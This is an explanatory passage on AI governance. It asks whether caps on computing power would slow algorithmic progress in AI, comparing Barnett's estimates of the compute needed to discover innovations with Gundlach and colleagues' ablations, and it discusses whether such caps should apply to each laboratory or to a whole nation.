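The inventors of the Transformer used a machine with less than a tenth of the rated speed of one H100. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can test them without training a whole model. Some of these, such as ZeRO, still required many chips.

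Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a strict cap on compute would have prevented. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. Sanderson and colleagues similarly conclude from their own experiments that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot prevent it, so governments also need to follow research on algorithms.

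By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablations that most of the gains they measured depended on growing compute, and they infer that progress would slow if developers had less of it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much the method helps at a given scale. Researchers could have invented the Transformer under almost any compute cap, but they would have gained much less from it if the cap had also applied to training runs.

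Under a cap that held everyone's training runs at a fixed size, effective compute should grow more slowly than the estimates for the frontier suggest. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, efficiency would improve about 9-fold in three years for developers whose compute keeps growing, but only about 2-fold for those with a small, fixed compute budget. The 2-fold figure comes from tiny training runs, so progress under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably fall between the two.

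Barnett's method probably understates how much compute research takes. He counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, not failed attempts or later tests of whether it still helps in large models. Denain and Wu's spending estimates, in which final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute, suggest this omission is serious. He also leaves out post-training and everything closed laboratories have kept secret. Because he gives all innovations equal weight, half of them could have produced much more or much less than half of the progress.

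Researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. They would test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising experiments sooner and perhaps look for different kinds of improvement. A compute cap too low for an experiment as it was originally run might therefore not have prevented the discovery.

Caps may become more effective as research takes more compute. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, Barnett finds that the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1× a year. If these trends continue, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap near those levels might slow research, although it would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

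Such a cap would have to apply to each laboratory or research group. A national limit would do much less, because a government could decide which projects got the chips. A state with a limit of one million H100s could give 100 research teams 1,000 chips each using only a tenth of its allowance.
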